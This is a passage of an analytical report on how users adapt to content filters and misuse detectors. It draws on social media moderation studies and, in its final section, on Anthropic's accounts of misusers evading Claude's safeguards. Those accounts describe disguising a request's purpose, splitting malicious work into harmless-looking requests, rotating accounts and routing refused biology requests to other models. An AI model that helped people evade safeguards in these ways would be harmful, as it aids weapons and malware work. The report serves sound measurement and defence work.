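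The least realistic assumption is probably that each side moves only once. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe defending the social network as a cycle. Attackers start a campaign, Facebook detects it and builds a response, the response works for a while, and the attackers notice and change their approach. The company tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, partly by relying on features that are hard for attackers to change. It often valued speed over accuracy. The engineers judged that a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000.

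Perdomo and colleagues allow for repeated retraining but assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used. This assumption fails when people remember and share what worked. A company that brought back last year's detector would face users who had already learned to get around it.

### Selection without learning

Recall can fall even if nobody responds to the detector at all. Suppose that 1,000 users each attempt one violation per round and that the company bans everyone it flags. The detector catches 90% of attempts by 900 of these users and 10% of attempts by the other 100, perhaps because they happen to write in a language that it handles badly. On average, the first three rounds go like this:

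| Round | Easily caught users | Hard-to-catch users | Violations | Flags | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 90 | 16 | 18% |

Nobody has changed their behaviour, but the bans have removed most of the people the detector catches easily. The bans cut violations by 91% in two rounds, but flags fell by 98%. An analyst who still assumed a recall of 82% would therefore estimate about 20 violations in the third round, when there were actually 90.

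The count is more misleading if new users replace the banned ones. Suppose one newcomer joins after each ban, and nine in ten newcomers are easy to catch, as in the original group. Hard-to-catch users stay much longer, so they accumulate until they make up half of all users. Flags then settle at 500 per round, down from 820, although users still attempt 1,000 violations per round.

Stein and colleagues report a selection effect on Facebook. Fake accounts were younger on average than legitimate ones because the company kept finding and disabling them. Any old fake accounts had escaped detection for a long time, so they were probably unrepresentative of fake accounts in general.

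In principle, a company can distinguish selection from adaptation by following the same users over time. Each user's chance of being flagged falls if users are adapting, but stays the same if selection alone is changing the mix of users. The two are harder to tell apart when banned people return with new accounts, because the company may count an old user who has adapted as a new one.

### What feedback tells the user

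How fast people adapt depends partly on what they learn from enforcement. They learn the most from an instant block, because they see straight away that a particular request failed. After several blocks and successes, a user has a rough idea of how likely each form of request is to be flagged. But a block also stops the output and lets a harmless user know that something went wrong.

A user who is banned after a delay learns that the company detected something, but not which of many actions led to the ban. The games company Blizzard periodically bans cheaters in its shooter Overwatch in large waves. It also avoids announcing improvements to its detection, so that it can catch people off guard. The waves typically cover tens of thousands of accounts, compared with about a thousand bans in an ordinary week. A weekly count of bans would therefore jump when a wave happened, even if the cheating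 had gone on for months. Other players have to put up with the cheaters until they are banned. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (2024) also found trade-offs between quick and delayed intervention.

A silent flag, which the company records without acting on it, reveals nothing to the user and so gives them no new reason to adapt. The flag stays useful for measurement, but the violation goes ahead. When Facebook suspected an account of phishing, it hid the account's messages from the intended victims but left them visible to the account itself, which stopped the harm without revealing the detection. An AI company would find this harder to do, because the person who receives a harmful output is usually the one who asked for it and will notice if it is missing.

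### Arguments for and against secrecy

Secrecy can at least delay evasion. Stein and colleagues obscured Facebook's responses so that attackers would take longer to notice and get around them. Among games companies, Blizzard withholds details of how cheating software works because those details could help people find workarounds, and Epic Games won't even disclose when it bans cheaters after a match or tournament. In *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, a talk about using machine learning to fight abuse on consumer websites, Freeman (2018) listed how to stop adversaries from learning the classifiers among the questions that anyone building such systems must answer.

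Hardt and colleagues had already argued that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because people respond to the chance of detection they think they face. Suppose the detector flags the alternative form in the earlier example with probability 0.6, but the user thinks the probability is 0.2. The user switches to that form expecting to gain 3.6, but loses 1.2 on average. The company catches more people and its count rises, but it deters nobody until users learn the true probability. A user who overestimates the detector will quit unnecessarily, so secrecy can also help a company whose detector is weaker than users believe.

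Theoretical work suggests that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that designs its classifier for people who know it, but then keeps it secret. People estimate the rule from what happened to others and aim for the boundary they think exists. Because many of them end up close to it, a small error in the estimate can change the result for a large group. The paper calls the resulting increase in the firm's errors the "price of opacity". It can be large, but in some cases it is negative, meaning that secrecy helped.

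Ghalme and colleagues' running example is a bank that wants to approve good applicants, so their result applies less directly to misuse. Secrecy hurts people who would have passed under a known rule but misjudge a secret one. When those people are seeking a forbidden output, the company wants them to fail. The harm from secrecy in AI misuse therefore probably falls mainly on harmless users, and unevenly among them. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan data, secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

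The other result, from *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), concerns repeated play in which people can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than if it had revealed the classifier. One factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is close to 1 if people give old classifiers almost as much weight as recent ones. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 10. Hiding the classifier can increase mistakes because people with long memories keep responding to old classifiers after the decision-maker has replaced them.

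These are worst-case results, and they assume that the decision-maker learns the correct label after every decision. An AI company rarely finds out whether a request it allowed was a violation, so the results are more useful as a warning about secrecy than as an estimate of how much harm it does.

A company can also publish its rules in full while keeping its detector secret. People then know what is forbidden, but the rules don't help someone flagged by mistake work out why. *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026), by the law firm Fenwick, describes a growing tension in the games industry between players, who want transparent and consistent decisions, and companies that want to protect their detection systems. Fenwick expects such disputes to reach the courts more often.

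## What users do when a filter blocks them

Social media platforms have filtered posts for much longer than AI companies have filtered requests, so researchers have had more time to observe how social media users respond. Some users switched to a form of posting or a place that the platform didn't control, as the best-response model predicts. Others posted less, and some didn't react, probably because they never noticed the filter.

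Some of these studies could not have detected users switching to violations that the platform's classifier misses. A researcher who measures the outcome with that same classifier will miss them too. A fall in measured violations is good evidence of deterrence only if the researcher's measure would also have caught the violations users might have switched to. A finding of no change is less open to this doubt, because users who switched to violations the classifier misses would have lowered the count.

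### New spellings and coded words

Some communities on Instagram treat eating disorders as a lifestyle rather than a threat to health. Instagram blocked searches for several of the tags these communities used and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor and colleagues analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had adopted variant spellings of the restricted tags, which became more complex over time. The groups that used variants had 15% to 30% higher participation and support, and their posts contained more material about self-harm.

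This is strong evidence of displacement because the researchers searched for the variant spellings. A count of posts under only the restricted tags would have fallen as people changed their spelling. But people who stopped posting don't appear in the data, so the study can't show how many the restrictions deterred. Participation may also have been higher only because the most committed members were the most likely to switch.

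Besides helping people evade filters, the new spellings apparently became a sign of belonging. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million posts from the same kind of community. Over time, the variants became more common and moved further from the original words. Newcomers adopted the most extreme ones, and those who did tended to stay active for longer. Posts with more distorted spellings also got more likes. The number of variants therefore overstates how many people were trying to get past a filter at any given time, and a workaround can outlast the restriction that prompted it.

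On TikTok, people call this kind of coded vocabulary "algospeak". Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators tried to predict how the platform's algorithm would treat their videos, and changed words to avoid moderation they considered unjustified while making sure their audience could still find the videos. Nineteen interviews can't show how common algospeak is or how often the original words would have led to a removal, but they do show that people with nothing forbidden to say also adapt to filters. When these people change their wording, the platform makes fewer false flags, so its total number of flags falls even though the number of violations stays the same.

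### Forums that left Reddit

Reddit is made up of user-run forums, and the company sometimes closes or restricts a whole forum. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two forums that moved to their own websites. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting in February 2020. It banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks condemned them to rejection, in November 2017. The data include more than 6 million posts by over 138,000 users from the 120 days before and after each measure.

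A count of violations in these two forums on Reddit would have fallen to almost nothing. The researchers counted posts on Reddit before the moderation measure and on the new websites afterwards, and fitted a trend line to each period. Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and by 73% for r/Incels. The r/Incels figure is larger partly because that forum had been growing. Compared with the level each forum's trend had reached by the day of the moderation measure, the fall was about 55% for both.

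Fewer people also joined. On trend, r/Incels was gaining about 225 newcomers a day by the time of the ban, and that number fell by an estimated 215 afterward. Reddit had made the forum easy to find, and the new website couldn't make it as easy to find.

Those who remained posted more per person because the people who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit, not because the bans had energised them. The researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites and found 8,651 matches for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. On average, these people posted less after moving. The most active quarter fell to about a quarter of their former output, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs, but some of that would have happened anyway because people selected for a busy period tend to be less busy in the next one.

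The results for toxicity were less encouraging. The researchers used Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a post is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They applied it to posts that mentioned each group's usual targets, such as leftists or women. For r/The_Donald, the share of these posts that scored as toxic immediately rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average, and then gradually fell. It also rose by about a third among the matched users, so the departure of milder members can't explain the whole increase. The share did not change significantly for r/Incels.

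Estimating the total number of toxic posts requires both volume and toxicity. If toxicity had risen by 42% across all posts from r/The_Donald while the number of posts fell by 55%, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by 36% (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64), far less than the near-total disappearance on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether a smaller but more toxic community does less harm.

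Counting posts doesn't require a detector, so rewording can't explain the fall in volume. The toxicity scores are harder to interpret because Reddit's moderation had probably kept some toxic posts out of the earlier data, and people on the new sites had less reason to hold back or disguise what they meant. The study's biggest gap is that it covered only one destination for each forum. Some members of r/Incels reportedly moved to another subreddit, which Reddit later banned too, so members' total posting probably fell by less than 55%.

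### People who stayed on Reddit

Closing a forum leaves its users free to post elsewhere on the same platform. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) examined two forums that Reddit banned in the summer of 2015. One, r/fatpeoplehate, mocked overweight people, and the other was violently racist. The researchers paired each of 22,211 users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second with someone from similar forums whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts.

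The researchers measured hate speech with lists of 100 words that were distinctive of each banned forum before the bans. They then went through the lists by hand and kept only the words that people mostly used hatefully, 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for the racist forum. By this measure, the gap in hate speech between the forums' users and the matched users they were compared with shrank after the bans by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Measured with all 100 words, the gap shrank by 82% and 59%.

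About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users also stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the users they were matched with. Others became much more active in forums where they had already posted, but hate speech in those forums didn't change significantly. Some users set up replacements for the banned forums, but within weeks users had abandoned these or Reddit had banned them.

A word list is a simple detector, but Reddit didn't enforce its bans with these lists, so people had no particular reason to avoid the words on them. However, the lists came from posts written before the bans and couldn't include vocabulary that people adopted later. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses hate speech expressed in other words. If these users had adopted new terms, as the eating-disorder communities did, the study would have recorded some of that shift in vocabulary as a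 fall in hate speech.

A second problem would remain even with a perfect word list. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier research on Reddit's bans included posts made inside the banned forums. Suppose someone writes half their posts in a hateful forum, where 1% of their words are slurs, and half elsewhere, where 0.1% are. Their average is 0.55%. If Reddit closes the forum and they carry on elsewhere exactly as before, their average falls by 82%, to 0.1%. Reddit then has less hate speech, but the drop doesn't show that the person has become less hateful or stopped posting hate speech on other sites.

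Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this by counting only comments outside the banned forums. They studied June 2020, when Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their users. Using 2.1 billion comments from that year, they identified 189,000 people who had commented in the larger banned forums. After the bans, these people used about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit, relative to other users. The difference held when they compared people within the same discussion, so these users hadn't simply moved to politer conversations.

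The people who had been most involved in the banned forums stayed on Reddit and wrote between 5% and 10% more comments in its other forums. They didn't appear to rebuild their communities there. Former members were more likely than before to reply to one another for only about a week, perhaps because they were discussing the bans.

The 20% fall is the better guide to how much people changed what they wrote in places that were still open to them. Excluding the banned forums may not account for the whole gap between 20% and 80%, because the two studies examined different bans and used different word lists.

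Even this figure depends on a list of slurs. The list included common online variants, but Di Lizia and Shevchenko warn that the results could be biased if many people were evading the ban. The comments also came from an archive that stored them two to three months after people wrote them. If moderators deleted more hateful comments under the new rules, the archive probably missed the text of some of them, which would look the same as users writing fewer slurs. The fall was also no larger among people who had spent more of their time in the banned forums. Losing a forum should matter most to its regulars, so the new site-wide rule may have had more effect than the closures.

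Cima and colleagues studied the same event in *The Great Ban* (2024), using 16 million comments by 17,000 users over 14 months. They found that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit and that the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average. The departures shouldn't all be attributed to the ban, because people leave Reddit all the time, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that users of the banned forums were no more likely to leave than other users.

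### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

Facebook acts on individual comments as well as banning groups and accounts. One of its classifiers scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. If a comment scores above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns the author.

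Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these thresholds as a natural experiment. Their data included 412 million English-language comments by 1.3 million US adults, from June to August 2022. A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is much like one that scores just below it, but Facebook is far more likely to delete it. If commenters' later behavior differs sharply at the threshold, the deletion is probably the cause. Researchers call this method regression discontinuity.

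Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold for other reasons and left up some above it, so the researchers divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if users whose comments scored just above the threshold had on average 0.05 fewer later violations than those just below it, and their comments were 40 percentage points more likely to be deleted, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 fewer violations.

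For people with no recent violations, having a comment deleted reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. Part of the reduction came from writing 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold. If those averages are a fair baseline, the share of their comments that Facebook acted on fell by roughly a quarter.

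Over 28 days, the effect on commenting was no longer statistically significant, but Facebook still hid or deleted 0.19 fewer of their comments. People seem to have returned to the conversation and behaved better, but the study measured behaviour by Facebook's own enforcement. After being warned that a comment had broken the rules, people could have expressed the same threat in a way that the classifier scored lower, and the study would have recorded this as better behaviour.

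The results for whole discussions are less open to this objection. The other participants received no warning and saw no sign of the deletion, so it gave them no new reason to disguise what they wrote. In threads with up to 20 comments, a deletion led to 0.88 fewer later interventions against them. This is a large effect, since threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 later interventions across all participants. In longer threads the effect wasn't significant. A likely explanation for the drop is that the others no longer had a violent comment to react to, though they also wrote fewer comments of any kind.

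Hiding comments had little effect on anyone. Over the next seven days, people whose comments were hidden had on average 0.007 more interventions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 fewer to 0.026 more. This rules out an effect nearly as large as that of deletion. An obvious reason is that people usually don't know their comments are hidden, so they have no cause to change.

That can't be the whole explanation, because hiding also takes a comment out of most people's sight, yet it didn't calm the rest of the discussion as deletion did. Perhaps comments near the lower threshold were too mild to provoke much of a reaction. The study can't separate the effect of telling the author from the effect of acting on a more serious comment. Because Facebook hid many of the comments just below the deletion threshold, the estimates for deletion show what deletion adds to hiding.

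### Nextdoor's unannounced filter

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, who join under their real names and addresses. Each trial had 100,000 users. Half had offensive content filtered from what they saw, and the other half saw everything.

The first trial, in 2022, hid comments only after a member had reported them and a model had judged them likely to be removed. Because many people had already seen a comment by then, views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. The second trial began in November 2023 and used Perspective to score content almost as soon as someone posted it. This filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Views of offensive comments were about 70% lower than in the unfiltered group.

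Neither filter significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or how much they wrote, and people wrote as much offensive content as before. In the second trial, Perspective was both the filter and one of the measures of offensive writing, so a fall in offensive writing would have raised the same doubt as on Facebook. But it didn't fall. Nor was there a significant change in the number of participants' posts and comments that other members reported, a measure that didn't depend on Perspective.

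The trials are weaker evidence about how authors respond to a filter than the headline result suggests, because Nextdoor randomised readers. The filter hid offensive posts from readers in the filtered group, whichever group the author was in. Authors in both groups therefore lost part of their audience in the same way, so comparing the groups can't show how they reacted to that loss. The trials tested whether people write less offensively when they see less offensive content. Facebook's results for hidden comments are more relevant to how authors respond.

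Offensive writing was also rare. In the second trial, participants wrote an average of about 0.002 offensive comments each over 60 days, or roughly 100 in a group of 50,000. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments, this is about 0.001 per person, or half the average. The filter could therefore have reduced offensive comments by a quarter without the researchers reliably detecting it.

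The results on what people saw are much firmer. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, with no detectable change in how many of them people wrote. A platform that reported only the share of views going to offensive posts would have shown a large improvement. That figure would have accurately reflected readers' exposure but not measured what people were writing.

Grüning and Katsaros suggest that a filter would be more likely to change users' behaviour if they were told about it. They cite a large randomised trial on Twitter in which a prompt asked users to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. Prompted users sent fewer of those replies and later wrote fewer offensive tweets. However, a prompt has the same ambiguity as Facebook's warning, because users learn from it which wording the detector flags.

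Outcomes recorded away from the platform can help resolve this ambiguity. Grüning and Katsaros also cite research associating NetzDG, a German law that made large platforms remove illegal content, with fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. The crime figures are useful because a new spelling may hide a post from a classifier but doesn't affect whether police record an assault. Many other things affect hate crime, though, so such evidence works best alongside data from the platform.

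### What happens to crime nearby

Criminologists have asked for decades whether preventing crime in one place just moves it elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks or security cameras. The evaluations included 574 observations of what happened to other places, times, targets or types of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of those observations.

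In 27%, the opposite happened and crime also fell where the measure didn't apply, which criminologists call "diffusion of benefits". One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where a measure ends, so they overestimate the risk nearby, like the user who quits because they think a detector is better than it is. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could work out the overall balance, measures usually prevented more crime than they moved to nearby areas. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) later reviewed policing focused on small areas and also found that nearby crime was more likely to fall than to rise.

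The Facebook threads look like a small case of diffusion, since deleting one person's comment reduced violations by others. But the 26% is a poor estimate of how often people will move when a platform blocks them. A burglar who gives up on one street has to find another, learn its routines and risk being seen there, while changing the spelling of a tag takes seconds.

Displaced crime is also easier to count than displaced online violations. If burglars move to the next street, their victims will usually report the break-ins, so researchers can find them in the police figures for that street. When users change an online violation into a form the detector misses, there may be no victim who notices it, and a private request to an AI model often has no victim. Even in crime prevention, researchers can find displacement only where they look for it, and although they can check neighbouring streets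 fairly easily, they may miss a burglar who switches to fraud.

### When people move and when they stop

The cases where a platform acted on people's own posts or forums differed in several ways that could explain the results.

| What the platform did | Did users notice? | Easiest alternative | Did a community share it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tags on Instagram | Yes | A new spelling | Yes | Many moved to variants |
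| Closed r/The_Donald and r/Incels to posts | Yes | A new website with a smaller audience | Yes, with leaders organising the move | Some moved, and total posting fell by about half |
| Banned hateful forums on Reddit in 2015 and 2020 | Yes | Other forums on Reddit | Briefly, in 2015 | Fewer known slurs |
| Deleted comments on Facebook | Yes, from a warning | Rewording the comment | Unknown | Fewer detected violations |
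| Hid comments on Facebook | Usually not | None needed | No | No clear change |

Noticing the filter seems to matter most, but it doesn't determine whether people stop or move. Instagram's users and the people Facebook warned both knew that something had happened, yet they appear to have responded differently.

Motive may explain the difference. Members of the eating-disorder communities wanted to find one another and keep posting about the same subject for years, so they had reason to put effort into finding a tag that worked. Someone who makes a threat during an argument on Facebook may no longer want to by the next day, so rewording it would be easy but would gain them little. This is an inference, since neither study measured what people wanted, and Facebook's outcome measure could have missed some rewording.

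Avoiding a filter can have drawbacks beyond the effort of changing a word. Moving to another website took little work for members of r/The_Donald, but they lost most of their audience and the supply of newcomers that came from being on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe earlier research on people who left Reddit in 2015, which found that the alternative platforms struggled to match its variety of communities. People who post in public need readers, so moving is unattractive if only part of the community moves. Someone who wants a private answer from an AI model doesn't lose an audience by switching to another one.

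In a community, one person can find a spelling that gets past the filter or set up another website, and thousands can then use it without having to experiment. The moderators of r/The_Donald created a backup site in 2019, months before Reddit stopped most members from posting, and promoted it at the top of the forum, so members already knew where to go. Displacement may therefore be sudden in an organised group but gradual among strangers, who each have to learn what the filter blocks.

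To carry on after a ban, a community also needs a new forum that stays open. In 2015, Reddit closed several replacements for r/fatpeoplehate soon after they appeared, so the members had nowhere to regroup and scattered among forums with different norms. Instagram restricted only a few tags, so the community stayed together and could agree on new ones. This may be why closing hateful forums reduced slurs while restricting tags mostly changed how users spelled them, although the Reddit studies could have missed new vocabulary.

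There are too few cases to separate these influences properly, and they differ in platform, year and kind of violation. The clearest example of displacement also comes from a study designed to find variants. People affected by the same measure respond differently, too. *The Great Ban* found that average toxicity fell by 6.6%, but that about 5% of users increased their toxicity by more than 70% of its earlier level. If a small group like that causes most of the serious harm, harm could rise even as average toxicity falls.

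## How misusers of AI models, and models in training, respond to detectors

Researchers could count r/The_Donald's posts after the community moved to its new website, but they can't follow someone who takes a forbidden request from one AI model to another, because the conversations are private and each company sees only its own traffic. Most public evidence about how misusers respond to detectors therefore comes from AI companies' own investigations, which begin with misuse that somebody caught.

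Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed example. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps. Some of the people involved disguised the purpose of their requests. Others spread a task over many requests or accounts, or moved it to another model. These tactics affect different counts and leave traces in different places.

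### Disguising a purpose

Many requests break a rule only because of what the user plans to do with the answer, and a detector that reads one request at a time has little information about that plan. In northern Yemen, a team developing guided rockets concealed what its software was for, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the team's requests. In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

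Disguise reduces flags and blocks on single requests, but the user's other activity may still reveal their purpose. The Yemeni team test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Information about who is asking can also help reveal the purpose. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every request related to a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever. Investigators looked further partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

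Some worrying requests pass because the detector isn't designed to stop them. The biological classifier is mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons. In two of the five biological cases, researchers worked on new toxins largely without interruption, and Anthropic says this was by design, since the same research could lead to painkillers. Even a classifier that caught everything its rule covers would not have flagged more in those two cases.

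Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that access to the most advanced biological help should depend partly on who the user is. If expert reviewers can't decide whether a request is a violation, they also can't give it a trusted label for a calibration set, so estimates of recall on such requests are unreliable.

### Spreading a task over requests and accounts

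Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was developing malware. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions.

Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests can reduce the number of flags it produces. If a detector flags a direct request with probability 0.9, each direct attempt produces 0.9 flags on average. If the user instead splits the task into 20 harmless-looking requests, the detector might flag each with probability 0.01, its ordinary false positive rate. The task then produces 0.2 flags on average, and 82% of the time it produces none. A reviewer who sees one of the flagged requests on its own will probably call it a false positive.

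Checking a random sample of unflagged requests can reveal other kinds of missed violations, but it wouldn't reveal this one, because no single request in the task breaks the rule. The detection count and the estimated prevalence would both fall while the user was still building the same thing. A reviewer would have to look at the requests together to see the violation.

A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play people who did not exist. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human. Claude could not detect the deception from any single conversation, because the instructions looked like those for ordinary role-play. The case could be counted as one violation for the whole operation, more than 4,700 for the personas,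 or about 2.4 million for the messages Claude wrote.

*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, describes a system that Anthropic began offering to some business customers on 23 November 2026. The system looks for misuse across many requests and opens a "Safety Case" when it finds a suspicious pattern. The customer's security staff read the transcripts and report back, while Anthropic receives only data about the case and can't read the conversations. A Safety Case is probably closer to a whole operation than a single flag is. But a count of confirmed cases would depend on how strictly customers judge their own users, and the system doesn't cover some traffic, including uploaded files and the results of batch requests.

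A count of banned accounts can also overstate how many misusers were stopped. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 16 million exchanges in total, to three Chinese AI companies that were distilling its models. Banning all of those accounts would add about 24,000 to a count of bans but stop at most three organisations.

One account can also represent many people. In September Anthropic described a single account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. Other misusers worked through stolen credentials, so their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer. A misuser's account may also contain no misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for attack drones, but the team had used eight of them only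 for ordinary freelance work.

Ranking misuse by number of accounts can give the opposite order from ranking it by traffic. Moonshot, one of the Chinese AI companies, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. Alibaba's distillation campaign used just over 3,500 accounts at its peak, but had nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude in a day. Moonshot's network was about 50% larger by number of accounts, but Alibaba's campaign was about 100 times larger by daily traffic.

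When misusers spread their activity over more accounts, each account is used less, so fewer stand out for heavy use. This may also raise the number of bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A weekly count of bans would have jumped, and traffic from the banned pool would have dropped to zero, but the copying continued. Anthropic could see this only by connecting the two pools to the same organisation. It now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts instead of banning them one at a time.

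Safeguards can block the highest share of requests before the main attack begins. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different way of trying to extract its reasoning, and Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then launched a larger attack using the methods that had worked. Anthropic therefore probably blocked a much smaller share of the company's requests during the attack than during the test. That drop would have wrongly suggested that the danger was decreasing as the larger attack began.

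AI can also speed up this kind of testing. A group of Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware and to rebuild it whenever one did. Facebook's engineers had tried to lengthen the time attackers took to notice a new defence and respond to it. Automation shortens that time, so developers' measurements of a detector's recall go out of date sooner.

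### Moving to another model

A user blocked by one model's safeguards can try a weaker model from the same company, a model from another company, or an open model, which anyone can download and run. In each case, the number of blocks on the original model falls, but who can see what the user does next depends on which model they switch to.

A company can still see users who move to one of its own weaker models. A researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models mostly gave clerical help and that a stronger one would have helped much more. If that is right, the move to weaker models reduced the harm in this case, even though the researcher sent thousands of messages.

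When a user moves to another company's model, the first company usually can no longer see what they do. The chikungunya application came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would normally refuse went to more permissive models, and tested that those requests did not reach Claude.

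The better this worked, the fewer of the platform's requests Anthropic would have blocked. Anthropic knew the research was progressing because Claude was still helping to edit documents about the same virus. Someone who looked only at the number of blocks might have thought the scientists had lost interest.

AI companies don't see requests to an open model running on a user's own computers. In one case, someone in Mali, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work but didn't affect the finished system, which was already in use and used models that ran locally.

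### Why so few cases involved the most guarded models

Anthropic's report covers misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the cases involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may work, but a model's absence from the report is weak evidence about how often people misuse it, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new and says that they aren't typical misuse. The cases can show that a kind of behaviour occurs, but not how common it is.

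Fable was also available on only about 65 of the 274 days from the start of December to the end of August, because it was released in June and temporarily withdrawn. If Fable received a tenth of all use on those days, and people misused it as often as other models, it would account for only about 2.4% of cases. A random selection of 30 cases would then have a 48% chance of including none that involved Fable. Investigations also take time, so Anthropic may not have finished looking into misuse from late summer. Mythos models aren't open to the general public, so far fewer people could misuse them.

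Another possible reason is that blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable go to Claude Opus 4.8, so an operation that began on Fable could look like misuse of Opus.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | People whom Fable blocks make fewer attempts and don't replace them with attempts elsewhere |
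| Displacement | The same people or organisations soon appear on weaker models or at other companies |
| Shorter or narrower availability | Misuse is as common on Fable as on other models after adjusting for the number of users and days |
| Passing on blocked requests | Logs show that some misuse of Opus began as requests to Fable |
| Missed cases | Reviews of unflagged traffic on Fable find misuse |

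The report contains direct evidence of displacement in at least one case. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up after Fable's safeguards made the attack less effective. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This evidence is unusually good because it shows why they switched as well as when.

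Zhipu's move doesn't show that displacement is more common than deterrence. Anthropic could observe it because one of the destinations was Anthropic's own model. Someone who gave up after one blocked request would hardly make a notable case, and Anthropic couldn't distinguish that person from someone who switched to an open model. To find out how often each happens, companies would have to track everyone Fable blocked, including the unremarkable users, and compare records. Anthropic does share findings about particular operations with other AI companies, but those findings don't count everyone who moved.

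Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 has the same weakness, although it covers more cases. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found all of the accounts, so the analysis couldn't include misuse that both had missed. Anthropic then used the results to update its classifiers, which should help it catch more accounts like these. But if other kinds of misuse remain hidden, they will make up a growing share of the misuse that Anthropic still misses.

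### Attacks with open models and resold access

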